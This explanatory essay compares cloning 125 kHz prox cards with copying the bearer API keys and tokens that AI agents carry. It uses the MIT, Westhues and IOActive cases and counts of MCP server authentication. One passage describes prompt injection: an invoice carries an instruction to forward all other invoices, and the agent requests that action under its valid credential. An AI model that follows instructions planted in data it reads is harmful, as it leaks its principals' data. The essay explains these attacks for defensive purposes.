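# Prox card cloning and AI agents' API keys: judging credentials that can be copied after one reading

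## Background: fixed identifiers, bearer keys and challenge-response

A prox card is a contactless door card that works at 125 kHz. When someone holds it near a reader, it transmits a fixed number, and the system opens the door if that number is on its list. The card does no cryptography, so any device that has picked up the number once can transmit it again, and the system cannot distinguish the copy from the card.

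Many AI agents gain access to other software in much the same way. An agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and calls tools or other agents. Agents usually reach these tools through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. The service often identifies the caller by an API key, a secret string that the agent's software sends with each request. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organizations run their agents on shared API keys and 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right.

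An API key is much longer than a prox card number, and it normally travels encrypted, while the card sends its number unencrypted by radio. How much these differences help depends on what the receiver checks.

### Stating a number and proving a right to it

Identification is stating who you are, while authentication is proving it. The *Glossary* published with the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an identifier as a data object that belongs to one unique entity in a given context. It defines authentication as the process by which a claimant proves "possession and control" of something tied to an account, such as a password or a cryptographic device. The verifier is the party that checks the proof, such as a door system, an API or a tool server.

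A fixed identifier, in the sense that matters for door cards, is a value that stays the same at every use and that some verifier accepts as proof of who is presenting it. A staff number on a payslip is also an identifier, but colleagues can know it without harm as long as nobody accepts it as proof of anything.

Unlike a staff number, an API key is supposed to be secret. But it both identifies the account and proves the right to use it, so the holder has to reveal the whole key every time they use it. If five agents share a key, the verifier can't tell from the key which agent is using it. OpenAI's *Can I share my API key with my teammate/coworker?* advises against sharing keys partly because it obscures who used what.

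Authorization then determines what the authenticated party may do. A credential's scope is the set of actions and data it permits.

### Two checks

In the first check, the holder sends a secret *k* with a request. The verifier looks *k* up in a list and accepts the request if it finds a match.

The second check uses a pair of keys. The holder has a private key *sk*, which it never sends, and the verifier has the matching public key, which anyone may know. For each request, the verifier sends a nonce *n*, a value it uses only once. The holder returns the signature Sign(*sk*, *n* and the request), and the verifier uses the public key to check whether it matches the nonce and the request.

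Suppose a billing agent wants to read invoice 12. Its key for the first check is 48213. For the second, it uses a miniature version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme. The private key is the exponent 7, and the public key is the exponent 3 with the modulus 33. The agent signs a number *m*, which is the nonce plus the invoice number to keep the sums small. To sign it, the agent computes *m*⁷ mod 33, the remainder after dividing *m*⁷ by 33. The verifier cubes the signature, takes the remainder again and should get *m* back.

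| | Looking up *k* | Signing a nonce |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier sends | nothing | nonce 5 |
| Agent sends | key 48213, "invoice 12" | "invoice 12", signature 17⁷ mod 33 = 8 |
| Verifier checks | 48213 is on the list | 8³ mod 33 = 17, and 5 + 12 = 17 |
| Eavesdropper now holds | 48213 | 5, 12 and 8 |
| Eavesdropper asks for invoice 12 again | sends 48213: accepted | gets nonce 2, sends 8: 8³ mod 33 is still 17, but 2 + 12 = 14, so refused |

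With the first check, the eavesdropper can also use the key 48213 to fetch invoice 13 or anything else within the key's scope. With the second, changing the request to invoice 13 invalidates the signature even while the original nonce is still open, because 5 + 13 is 18, not 17. The correct answer to nonce 2 would have been 20, and computing it requires the private exponent.

(The toy is breakable, of course. Anyone can factor 33 and recover the 7, whereas real RSA keys run to hundreds of digits. Real systems also mix the nonce and the request with a hash function. Plain addition would let one signature serve both for nonce 5 with invoice 12 and for nonce 4 with invoice 13.)

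The eavesdropper's second attempt is a replay attack, which means resending captured messages to pass as the party that first sent them. Challenge-response prevents this by having the verifier send a fresh value, to which the holder returns an answer that can only be produced with the secret. If the holder answers by signing with a private key, it shows that it has the key without sending it, which is called proof of possession.

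Protection against replay depends more on the nonce than on the signature. NIST notes that a digital signature by itself gives no such protection, so a vendor can truthfully advertise signed requests while its servers accept the same request twice. The verifier must also never repeat a nonce under the same key, or an old recording will work again. A nonce can be predictable, but random challenges prevent an attack that predictable ones allow. If the verifier just counts upwards, an attacker who briefly gets the holder to answer challenges can collect answers to future challenges and use them later.

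Challenge-response can also work without a key pair. Both sides hold the same secret, and the holder returns a hash of the challenge and the secret. This version resists replay just as well, but a thief who copies the verifier's store of shared secrets can impersonate every holder, whereas copying a list of public keys doesn't let a thief impersonate anyone. In both versions, the exchange doesn't reveal the holder's secret, but anyone who copies that secret another way, such as by reading a private key from a readable file, can answer every future challenge.

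### The credentials that agents carry

The standard name for a credential of the first kind is a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines it as a token that every party in possession of it can use in the same ways, without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. A bearer key is a secret that works the same way. The holder sends the whole key and the verifier checks nothing else, so anyone who has the key can use it.

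Most API keys are bearer keys. A service issues one to a customer, the customer's software sends it with every request, and it typically works until someone revokes it. Revoking an OpenAI key takes effect within a few seconds, according to the company's *API Overview*. OpenAI's API also accepts short-lived access tokens, which are bearer credentials too.

A program can use a personal access token in place of a person's password to act on that person's account. *Managing your personal access tokens*, from the code-hosting service GitHub, advises users to treat these tokens like passwords. A program with a GitHub token can do whatever the token's owner can do, except what the token's scopes rule out. The owner can set an expiry date or, unless the organization forbids it, create a token that never expires.

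OAuth is a standard for granting a program limited access without giving it the owner's password. The owner approves the grant, an authorization server issues an access token, and the program presents the token to the service. The token has a scope and usually a short life; the one in Jones and Hardt's sample response expires after 3,600 seconds. By default it is still a bearer credential, so anyone who holds a copy can use it until it expires, though for less time than a copied API key and perhaps for fewer things.

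When a program sends no token, or an expired one, the server's refusal includes what the OAuth documents call a "challenge". This challenge tells the program which kind of token to send but contains no nonce, and the program answers with the same string it will send next time. An OAuth extension called PKCE does pair a secret with a matching challenge, but it protects the step at which the program collects its token. Finding either feature in a design therefore doesn't show that the requests that follow require proof of possession.

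TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the encryption behind web addresses that begin with "https". It hides traffic from listeners on the network and lets the program check the server's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right server. The program can also use a certificate to authenticate itself to the server, though ordinary connections don't require this. Jones and Hardt make TLS compulsory for bearer tokens because anyone who obtains a token can use it. The eavesdropper in the table above therefore couldn't copy a key just by listening to a well-run API connection, as someone can with a prox card. But TLS protects the key only in transit. The key is readable where the program stores it and when it reaches the server, and a server that writes it to a log creates another copy.

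### How an agent calls a tool

The language model in an agent does not log in anywhere. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. If a user asks an agent whether a customer has paid invoice 12, the sequence runs roughly like this:

1. The program around the model sends it the question, with a list of available tools and the arguments that each one takes.
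2. The model returns a structured request: the name of an invoice tool and the argument 12.
3. The program attaches a credential and sends the request to the tool server.
4. The tool server checks the credential and its scope, looks up the invoice and returns the result.
5. The program passes the result to the model, which either answers the user or asks for another action.

The model picks the action and the program holds the key, so the key doesn't need to appear in the text the model reads. A careless developer can still put it there.

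The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to Granados (2026). Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when the July 2026 revision was released. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the program around the model the host. The host runs one client for each tool server, and each client talks only to that server.

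Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. When a remote server uses it, the client sends an OAuth access token as a bearer token in every request, and the server must check that the token is valid and was issued for that server. The second check limits where a copied token works, but anyone who has the copy can use it there. Tool servers that run on the user's machine and talk to the client directly take their credentials from the environment, the settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts.

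A tool server often relies on another service. It may be a thin wrapper around another company's API, in which case it needs its own credential for that API. The specification forbids the server to pass along the token it received from the client. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, found that servers often use custom code to log in to the downstream service. One tool call can therefore involve two or more credential checks, and a strong check at the first server is little evidence that the next is strong.

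Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also gives an example of a string whose role depends on what the verifier does with it. A shopping tool might create a basket and return a handle such as "bsk_a1b2c3", which the model then quotes when it adds an item. According to the guidance, "a handle is a name, not a capability" on a server that authenticates its callers, so the server should check on every call that the caller may use that basket. On a server that authenticates nobody, the handle is necessarily a bearer token, because anyone who knows it can use the basket. It should then be hard to guess and should expire.

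### Copying, guessing and misuse

A credential can fail in three ways, and they call for different repairs.

Someone can copy a fixed identifier or a bearer key after reading it once, without any mathematics. Use of a copied bearer key is hard to detect because the rightful program sends the same string every time, so a replay looks like ordinary use. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) describes how requests made with stolen tokens "appear legitimate" to the server.

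An attacker can guess a key. The difficulty depends on the number of possible values, which cryptographers measure as entropy: a value with *b* bits of entropy is as uncertain as *b* tosses of a fair coin. A random five-digit key has about 16.6 bits. At ten tries a second, an attacker can try all 100,000 values in under three hours. If 500 of them are valid, one try in 200 succeeds and the first hit takes about 20 seconds. The MCP guidance on handles suggests a type of random identifier with 122 random bits. At a billion tries a second, trying every value would take more than 10²⁰ years. Limiting the rate of attempts also helps, and is the main defence for short keys. Longer keys and rate limits don't prevent copying, since a long key is as easy to copy as a short one.

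An attacker can also get the rightful holder to misuse a credential. NIST describes a web attack called cross-site request forgery, in which a customer with a bank's site open clicks a malicious link in an email, and the browser sends the bank a transfer order inside the customer's genuine session. The attacker never learns the password. The corresponding danger for agents is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text as data but follows it as an instruction. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction to forward all other invoices to some address. If the model follows that instruction and requests the action, the program attaches the credential as usual.

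Challenge-response does not prevent this. The verifier sends a fresh nonce, the program signs it together with the forged request, and the signature is valid. Anyone who later reads the tool server's log will find the right key, the right program and very likely the usual network address.

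## What the copying of prox cards showed

Public accounts of people copying prox cards go back more than twenty years. Most describe staged demonstrations, so they are better evidence of what a card copier can do than of how often burglars used one. They also record how vendors responded and what the equipment eventually cost.

### What the card sends

A prox card has no battery. The reader powers the card's chip with a steady radio signal that carries no information, and the chip repeats its number for as long as the power lasts. The Flexpass, a card sold under the Motorola and Indala names, makes "no attempt at security," according to *Practical Attacks on a Proximity Card* (Westhues, 2005), and the reader only checks the number against its list.

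In many installations the list sits in a control panel behind the reader. HID's *Understanding Card Data Formats* (2006), a white paper from one of the largest makers of prox cards, explains that the reader only converts the radio signal into electrical pulses and passes the whole string to the panel. The panel rejects strings that don't fit the expected format, then looks for the number on the list.

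The most common format has 26 bits:

| Bits | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | leading parity bit | 0 |
| 8 | facility code, usually shared by a site's cards | 00001100 (12) |
| 16 | card number | 0000110110000000 (3456) |
| 1 | trailing parity bit | 1 |

The parity bits only catch transmission errors. The leading bit makes the number of ones in the first 13 bits even (two, in the example), and the trailing bit makes the number of ones in the last 13 odd (five). If interference flips a single bit, one of the counts comes out wrong and the panel can discard the reading. A copy includes the parity bits, so it passes this check.

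The format allows 255 facility codes with 65,535 card numbers each, or 16,711,425 different cards. HID does not stop customers from ordering duplicates in this format. Two companies can therefore own identical cards without anyone copying one, and staff whose cards are on both companies' lists can open doors at both. Card numbers normally run in sequence, so the holder of card 3456 can make a good guess at a colleague's number.

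### Copies that opened doors

*No Need to Swipe* quotes a news report from when MIT began to replace its magnetic-stripe cards with prox cards. The report warned that someone might covertly copy a card in a student's pocket, but added, "Nobody has demonstrated this." Demonstrations soon followed. 2600's *Proximity Cards* (2002), the description of a talk at a hacker conference that July, describes a speaker called Delchi collecting card data by bumping into people in lifts and on the subway. It promises a working prototype but gives no results.

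Mandel, Roach and Winstein studied MIT's own cards in 2004 and reported the results in *MIT Proximity Card Vulnerabilities*. Each card broadcast a repeating sequence of 224 bits. Of these, 52 were the same by design, and only 32 of the other 172 varied among the cards they had seen. They then recorded a card's broadcast and opened the door of a piano room by replaying it with a transmitter that cost $30 to build.

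Their receiver could read a card from two feet away, and they thought five feet was realistic. The old magnetic stripe was also easy to copy, but a thief had to get hold of the card first, and a stripe writer cost about $250. The new card was easier to copy on both counts. According to *The MIT ID Card System*, a student report by Agrawal, Bhargava and colleagues (2004), MIT had more than 27,000 card records and about 700 readers by then. The report also concluded that the data from one session is enough to make a duplicate.

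Jonathan Westhues, then an undergraduate in electrical engineering, presented a copier for the Flexpass card in 2005. The abstract of *Practical Attacks on a Prox Card* puts the copier's cost at under $100 and compares the method to taking a wax impression of a key, except that it works from inches or feet away while the card stays in its owner's wallet. In the slides, Westhues called the basic attack easy and noted that other people had already done it.

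In the best-known test, in 2006, state senator Joe Simitian had a security expert try the entry cards at the California State Capitol. *California Bans RFID Skimming* (Jones, 2008) reports Simitian's account that the expert copied the senator's card in a second and walked through a locked entrance with the copy minutes later. Computerwoche's *Lawmakers working to ban hacked RFID door cards* (2007) reports that the expert got past the card system of the building's garage instead, and that Motorola had made the cards. Both versions rely on the account of Simitian, who was campaigning for new laws at the time, but neither describes anything beyond what the MIT group had measured.

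One of those laws, passed in California in 2008, made it illegal to read someone's card without their knowledge and permission, with exceptions for emergency medical workers and for police with a warrant. Prosecutors could then charge people who copied cards this way, but the doors still accepted any device that sent the right number.

It is hard to say how much of this happened outside demonstrations. According to Computerwoche, HID said in 2007 that attackers were not skimming its cards on a wide scale, and the accounts above include no burglary that would contradict it. But when someone uses a copied card, the door log records the owner's number, and the owner still has the original. Few victims would have had reason to suspect a copy, so the lack of reports is weak evidence either way.

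### Why disguising the number failed

Indala, which supplied MIT's cards, had assured the university that the data on them was "encrypted", according to Agrawal and colleagues. Mandel and colleagues collected the chip numbers and magnetic-stripe numbers of eight people, compared them, and worked out the scheme in ten hours. The product, called FlexSecur, rearranged the bits and added a constant, which was the same on every card they tested. When the student authors asked an Indala sales representative about the finding, the representative had not heard of it and would not comment.

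A simplified example with decimal numbers shows the two separate flaws. Suppose a cardholder's number is 1234, and the vendor disguises it by reversing the digits and adding 1111. The card then sends 4321 + 1111 = 5432, and the card reader subtracts 1111 and reverses the digits to recover 1234.

- The disguise is weak. Anyone who knows both numbers for one card, and who has spotted the reversal, can find the constant with a single subtraction (5432 − 4321 = 1111). They can then decode every other card.
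- A thief who only wants to open the door doesn't need to decode anything. The thief's device sends 5432, and the reader helpfully turns it into 1234.

A better cipher would have hidden the number more securely, but a copied card would still have opened the door because the encrypted number would have been the same at every use. Westhues writes in the 2005 slides that encrypting the number before writing it to the card doesn't prevent replay, and that an eavesdropper would probably not even notice the encryption.

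Westhues also calls such encryption "not useless", and at MIT real encryption would have protected students' money, though not the doors. The card's chip and magnetic stripe held the same underlying number, and the stripe gave access to TechCASH, the accounts that students used to buy things. MIT's card office had reused the number because the door panels could store only about 20,000 identifiers and the office had already issued more than 10,000 cards. Once FlexSecur was broken, someone who read a card through a student's bag could also work out the stripe number and spend the student's money. Mandel and colleagues recommended giving the chip and the stripe separate numbers, recalling the cards already issued and removing the system from MIT's nuclear reactor.

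HID relied instead on keeping the card format secret. In its white paper, HID says that the security industry does not want formats known and often changes them. In one premium format, Corporate 1000, the card number may be split into several parts and scattered along a 35-bit string. HID argues that a stranger who finds a card therefore can't tell where or how to use it. That is reasonable for a card dropped in the street, but secrecy doesn't help against someone who reads the card of an employee leaving the building, since that person knows which door to try and can replay the string without understanding it.

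(Corporate 1000 does solve the problem of duplicates. HID guarantees that no other customer gets the same format, and it requires the customer's written permission before an installer can order cards. This controls who can buy genuine cards. A person with a copier has no need to order one.)

Some cards powered by the reader could already do real encryption in 2004. Agrawal and colleagues blamed the hardware, arguing that no card powered this way could, but their own report describes contactless smart cards that draw power from the reader and do cryptography. Westhues told the 2005 audience that cards with challenge-response were already on sale. They cost more because they needed more circuitry and two-way communication with the reader.

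### The dispute between HID and IOActive

By 2007, specialists already knew that prox cards could be copied. The issue became a public dispute when Chris Paget, director of research and development at the Seattle security firm IOActive, built a copier for HID's cards. According to Urgent Communications' *HID protects its turf* (2007), Paget used information from the internet and $20 worth of parts from eBay, and HID's cards opened the doors of Paget's office building.

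IOActive showed the device at the RSA security conference in early February 2007, where HID's staff learned of it. Paget was due to give a talk on how it worked at the Black Hat conference near Washington on February 28. The week before, HID sent IOActive a letter. *BlackHat Presenters Threatened with Patent Suit for Exposing RFID Vulnerability* (Ozer, 2007), written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California, reported that the letter warned of "further liability" for infringing HID's intellectual property, and that HID had two patents in mind. IOActive withdrew the talk. *Black Hat 'RFID' Compromise Is A Win For Security* (Greenemeier, 2007) reported that IOActive gave a revised version, which did not mention HID, after hours of negotiation on the day of the talk.

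HID denied threatening anyone. *HID Global statement on IOActive withdrawing their Black Hat presentation* (Help Net Security, 2007) says that the company "simply informed" IOActive of its patents, never asked for the talk to be cancelled, and was surprised when IOActive cancelled it. Kathleen Carroll, HID's director of government relations, told Urgent Communications that people had demonstrated cloning before, but the company was worried this time because Paget seemed about to publish source code and schematics, which it regarded as patent infringement. Mike Davis, its director of intellectual property, gave a second reason in Computer Weekly's *RFID cloning presentation moves forward despite legal threats*, saying that publishing them in full would induce people to attack HID's customers.

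IOActive responded by showing excerpts from HID's letter, which the blog Shostack + Friends (2007) published alongside HID's denial. One excerpt reads "hereby demand that you refrain from publishing any information at any public forum". HID wrote that if Paget refused, it would pursue every available remedy against both Paget and IOActive. Paget told Computer Weekly that defence costs alone would have put the firm out of business. Later that year, in *RFID for Beginners++*, Paget (2007) put the cost of the patent lawyers at $10 million.

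Those lines are hard to read as anything but a threat to sue. HID's narrower claim, that it wanted the talk amended and not cancelled, is easier to defend, because Computer Weekly describes the demand as being about HID's patented technologies. In *Patently Bad Move Gags Critics*, Granick, a lawyer but not a patent lawyer, called HID's legal claim "both colorable and totally weak", meaning that it was arguable in law but worth at most a few times the licence fee for a single device.

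HID did not dispute that its proximity cards could be copied. Its statement accepts that cloning one may be possible "under certain conditions". Paget pointed out that a white paper on HID's website had said as much for more than two years, and Computer Weekly's *Black Hat presenter nixes RFID cloning demo under pressure* notes that HID used such a paper to promote its newer smart card over prox. Keeping the schematics out of one talk may have stopped a few people from cloning HID customers' cards, but it didn't make the cards harder to copy, and IOActive had already shown that a copy worked.

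Two weeks later, HID's chief executive, Denis Hébert, advised customers in an open letter. *HID Lists RFID Security Steps* (Higgins, 2007) quotes him as saying that prox card systems are secure when customers combine them with proper procedures and, where necessary, cameras, keypads or fingerprint readers. A keypad helps because the PIN isn't on the card, and Paget recommended one too. HID's suggestion that staff report lost cards at once deals with theft but not with copying, since someone whose card has been copied still has it.

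### What a copier costs

At first, copying a card took someone who could build radio equipment, but retailers later sold finished copiers. IPVM, a publication that tests security equipment, bought one for $30 and tried it on more than 15 cards in several formats. According to IPVM's *Hack Your Access Control With This $30 HID 125kHz Card Copier*, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, every copy worked, and the access system's records showed no difference between a copy and the factory original. The copier had to be held within an inch of the card and took less than five seconds to read it.

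Haskins and Stevado (2023) found a prox card copier for sale on Amazon at $41.50. Their paper, *Unlocking doors from half a continent away*, is mainly about one of the card's successors.

| Year | Source | What it took to copy a card |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Mandel and colleagues | a home-made transmitter for $30, plus a receiver |
| 2005 | Westhues | a home-made device for under $100 |
| 2007 | Urgent Communications | a home-made device from $20 of parts |
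| 2017–2021 | IPVM | a finished copier for $30, or from $10 for the simplest cards |
| 2023 | Haskins and Stevado | a finished copier for $41.50 |

Copying a card came to require less skill. In 2004 it was a project for three people with laboratory equipment, and by 2017 a person could buy a copying device online that came with blank key fobs. The prices do not fall steadily, and they aren't strictly comparable, because the early ones cover parts but not the builder's time.

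### Five predictions for agents' keys

None of these people was writing about software agents. The predictions below are inferences from the history of prox cards, and the evidence about API keys may well contradict some of them.

1. **One reading yields a working copy.** The MIT group needed a single recording, and the expert at the Capitol needed about a second. If bearer keys behave the same way, anyone who sees a key once, in a file or a log for example, should be able to use it from their own machine without any further work. The prediction fails wherever the service also checks something that the reader of the key doesn't have.

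2. **The verifier cannot tell the copy from the original.** This was true of IPVM's copies as far as the access system was concerned. A guard with the door log could still notice a card in use while its owner was on holiday. An API request brings more context with it than a card does, such as the network address it came from, so a service that looks at the context has a better chance than a door of spotting a copy. The prediction is about the key alone.

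3. **Disguising the key does not help.** FlexSecur and the secret formats both failed because the disguised value was itself a fixed value that the reader accepted. A program that stores its key in scrambled form likewise has to unscramble it before use, and anyone who reads the key as the program sends it has all they need. TLS is different, because it encrypts each connection afresh and so leaves no fixed value to replay.

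4. **Copying gets cheaper.** Here the comparison needs some adjustment, because a key is text and duplicating text already costs nothing. What can get cheaper is finding keys to copy. The card's history suggests that ready-made tools will appear for this, and that people who could never have written them will use them. This is a weaker inference than the ones above, since it rests on how one market developed and not on how the credential works.

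5. **The old credential stays accepted long after better ones exist.** HID began selling a card with cryptography in 2002, before most of these demonstrations, yet IPVM still found millions of 125 kHz credentials in daily circulation. One reason may be who does the buying. Paul Proctor, an analyst at Gartner, told Computer Weekly that facility managers often chose the cards without involving the IT staff who would have known about the problem. Another is that many users accept the risk. When Agrawal and colleagues asked 513 MIT students, mostly undergraduates in dormitories, whether the convenience of the new cards was worth the chance that someone would get their number, 214 said it was and 241 said it wasn't. For agents, the equivalent would be services that offer short-lived or key-bound tokens (tokens that work only with proof of possession of a particular private key) and go on accepting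 the old API keys beside them.

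## Sorting an agent's credentials: which can be reused after one reading

A credential's name is a poor guide to whether a stranger can reuse it. People use "token" both for values that anyone can replay and for values that are useless without a private key. It is more reliable to look at what passes between the holder and the verifier, and to ask three questions:

1. Does the holder send the same value each time?
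2. Does the verifier contribute anything fresh, such as a nonce?
3. Does the holder hand over the secret itself?

For a prox card the answers are yes, no and yes, and a recording of one use opens the door from then on. All three answers are reversed for a signed nonce, and a recording of it can't be used again.

Some designs only partly prevent reuse. Suppose a payroll agent signs each request with a private key, but the verifier sends no nonce and keeps no record of past requests. Someone who records the request "pay Ann $500" can't alter it, but they can send it again, and the system pays Ann twice. With a printed list of single-use codes, a thief can't reuse a spent code but can read an unspent one and use it before the owner does.

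The questions apply to everything the verifier requires. A client certificate is the same file at every use and isn't secret, but the server also requires a signature, made with the matching private key, over a random value it has just chosen. A thief who copies only the certificate therefore can't authenticate. If a service accepts either a certificate or an API key, it should get the same answers as an API key, because a thief can choose the easier option.

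The table gives the answers for credentials that agents carry, with the prox card for comparison. A refresh token is a value that a program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires, so the user doesn't have to approve access again.

| Credential | Same value each time? | Anything fresh from the verifier? | Secret handed over? | Usual lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prox card | yes | no | yes (the number is all there is) | until someone takes it off the list |
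| API key | yes | no | yes | until someone revokes it |
| Personal access token | yes | no | yes | until the expiry date its owner chose, or indefinitely |
| OAuth access token | yes, until it expires | no | yes | short, often about an hour |
| Refresh token | yes, unless the server replaces it at each use | no | yes | longer than the access tokens it fetches |
| Client certificate | certificate yes, signature no | yes | no | until the expiry date in the certificate |
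| Key-bound token | token yes, proof no | depends on the scheme | token yes, private key no | usually that of an ordinary access token |

Someone who reads the traffic or the server's logs can't reuse a client certificate or a key-bound token, but someone who copies the private key can. Credential lifetimes are only conventions, and an administrator can issue an access token that lasts a year.

### A short-lived copy still works

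An OAuth access token gets the same three answers as an API key. The token in Jones and Hardt's example lasts 3,600 seconds, so a copy made ten minutes after the server issues it works for the remaining 3,000 seconds. A building that renumbered its prox cards every midnight would have the same problem, since a card copied at nine in the morning would open doors for another fifteen hours.

Expiry makes old copies worthless. An access token in last month's log has expired, while an API key in the same log probably still works. But expiry does little against someone who can keep reading. If a server writes every token to a log and a thief can read that log, the thief gets a new token each hour and never loses access.

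Refresh tokens can also cancel the benefit. If a program stores its refresh token beside the access token, a thief who copies both may be able to keep fetching new access tokens. OAuth partly defends against this by giving the program its own secret, which it must present with the refresh token. However, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, point out that MCP clients often run on users' machines, where they can't reliably protect such a secret.

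Some authorization servers instead replace the refresh token at every use. A thief who uses a copied token before the rightful program does still obtains an access token. When the program then presents the same refresh token, the reuse reveals that two parties hold it, which a prox card system has no similar way to detect.

### What tool servers ask for

Zhou and colleagues also counted the credentials that remote MCP servers require from the programs that connect to them. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for services exposed on the internet, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They then used a script to try opening an MCP connection to each address, and 7,973 responded as live MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these and found one false positive.

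Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without a credential. Another 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29.00%) used a static token or an API key, which typically works until someone revokes it. This last group made up nearly half (49%) of the servers that required a credential. OAuth access tokens are shorter-lived, but they are normally still bearer tokens.

An attacker who finds an open server doesn't need to copy a credential. Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 customer records, including names, email addresses and phone numbers.

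The percentages count addresses, and one service can have several. The researchers examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers and excluded 387 as redundant, for example because several were instances of one deployment. They excluded another 32 that turned out to require no authentication. If duplicates are rarer or more common in the other categories, the true shares of services could differ by several percentage points.

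The study has no category for client certificates or key-bound tokens, so it can't show how rare they are. It may also have left out some servers that use certificates, because a server that requires a client certificate would probably have closed the connection before the script got an MCP response.

Using OAuth doesn't show that a server is well built, either. The researchers were able to test 119 of the OAuth servers from end to end, and they found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Many of these flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The flaws are in how servers register programs and issue tokens. An attacker who can trick a server into issuing a token doesn't need to copy one, so the three questions don't cover these flaws.

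Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found no OAuth on 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) in July 2026, compared with about 70% in the Fudan-led count. Padilla wrongly calls these servers unauthenticated, since a server without OAuth may still require an API key. In the one run that counted servers needing no credential at all, Padilla found 106 of 464 (23%). Three days later, 193 of those 464 servers were gone, so any such count applies only to the week it was taken.

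*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan by Knostic that found about 2,000 MCP servers, all without authentication. That result isn't typical of the two later scans, in which most servers required some credential. The Fudan-led count is the best of these to rely on because it is the largest and counts servers with static keys separately from those with no authentication.

### What the servers carry themselves

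*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) examines the credentials that tool servers use to access the services behind them. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells credential security products, and the write-up promotes them.

The Astrix team downloaded the README files (developers' descriptions of their code) from 5,205 GitHub repositories and used a language model to classify the credentials each server expected. By this classification, about 88% of servers needed credentials. About 53% used API keys or personal access tokens, which Skverer describes as long-lived and rarely rotated, and 8.5% used OAuth. For another 26.4%, the model could not identify the type.

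Those three shares add up to the 88%. Depending on what the unidentified group contains, static credentials could account for 53% to 79% of servers, and OAuth for 8.5% to 35%. Some servers in that group may mention a credential without needing one. The sample is also smaller than the advertised 5,200 servers. About 30% of the repositories did not contain real MCP servers, so the percentages are probably based on fewer than 4,000.

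Astrix benefits if customers worry about static keys, but the main result is plausible, and Skverer is open about where the language model struggled. Part of the cause is outside the developers' control, because some services that tool servers call don't support OAuth.

The free tool that Astrix released with the study keeps a server's key in a vault and fetches it when the server starts. The key can be read in fewer places because it no longer sits in a configuration file. But the server still sends the same key in full with every request, and Skverer acknowledges that the tool doesn't address how long the key lasts.

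| | Zhou and colleagues | Skverer |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 7,973 live servers on the internet | README files from 5,205 code repositories |
| Credential counted | what a program shows the tool server | what the tool server shows the service behind it |
| Method | connecting to each server | a language model reading each description |
| No credential | 40.55% | about 12% |
| Static key or token | 29.00% | about 53% |
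| OAuth | 30.45% | about 8.5% |
| Type unclear | none | 26.4% |

The two studies covered different checks, so their results don't contradict each other. Suppose a billing agent uses OAuth to log in to an invoice server, which then uses an API key to fetch invoices from an accounting service. The Fudan-led team would count this server under OAuth, and Astrix would count it under static keys. Public code also includes many servers that run on the user's own machine. Internet search engines can't find those, and the program that starts one usually needs no credential to reach it. The gap between 8.5% and 30.45% is therefore not evidence that OAuth use grew between the two studies.

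Someone assessing the billing agent has to ask the three questions about both credentials, because a thief who copies the API key can access the accounting service without going through the OAuth check.

Zhou and colleagues note that static keys are common where there is a single user or where someone sets up each connection by hand, so a static key isn't always a sign of carelessness. OAuth's main attraction is that many users can link their own accounts, which matters little when there is only one.

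### What agents ask of other agents

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent delegate a task to another, possibly at a different company. Google published it in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that the number of supporting organizations has roughly tripled since then. Version 1.0 dates from March 2026, according to *A2A v1.0*, a two-part guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026).

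An agent that accepts tasks publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes what the agent does, where to reach it and which credentials it accepts. Despite the name, the file isn't a credential.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows five types of authentication scheme. The calling agent obtains a suitable credential beforehand, outside A2A, and includes it in every request.

| Scheme on the Agent Card | What the caller sends | Reusable after one reading? |
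|---|---|---|
| API key | the key, in a header, a cookie or the web address | yes |
| HTTP authentication | a password (Basic) or a token (Bearer), among other options | yes, for Basic and Bearer |
| OAuth 2.0 | an access token | yes, until it expires, unless it is key-bound |
| OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth | usually a token | as for OAuth |
| Mutual TLS | a client certificate and a fresh signature | no |

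Mutual TLS is the only one of the five that always prevents reuse. HTTP authentication can prevent it if the agent names a scheme such as Digest, in which the server sends a nonce, but the specification's sample requests all use bearer tokens. The Agent Card has no dedicated field for declaring that OAuth tokens must be key-bound, so a caller would have to learn this from the free-text description or from the settings that the OAuth server publishes.

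An agent can also declare no security scheme. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data format, does not mark the security fields as required.

There are no good figures on which credential schemes agents use. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains and found only 310 valid Agent Cards, which they don't break down by credential. Their search could not reach agents on company networks and may have missed cards on subdomains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls bearer tokens standard for enterprise deployments, suggests API keys for internal use and reserves mutual TLS for high-security settings. If developers follow this textbook's advice, most calls between agents carry a credential that works when copied.

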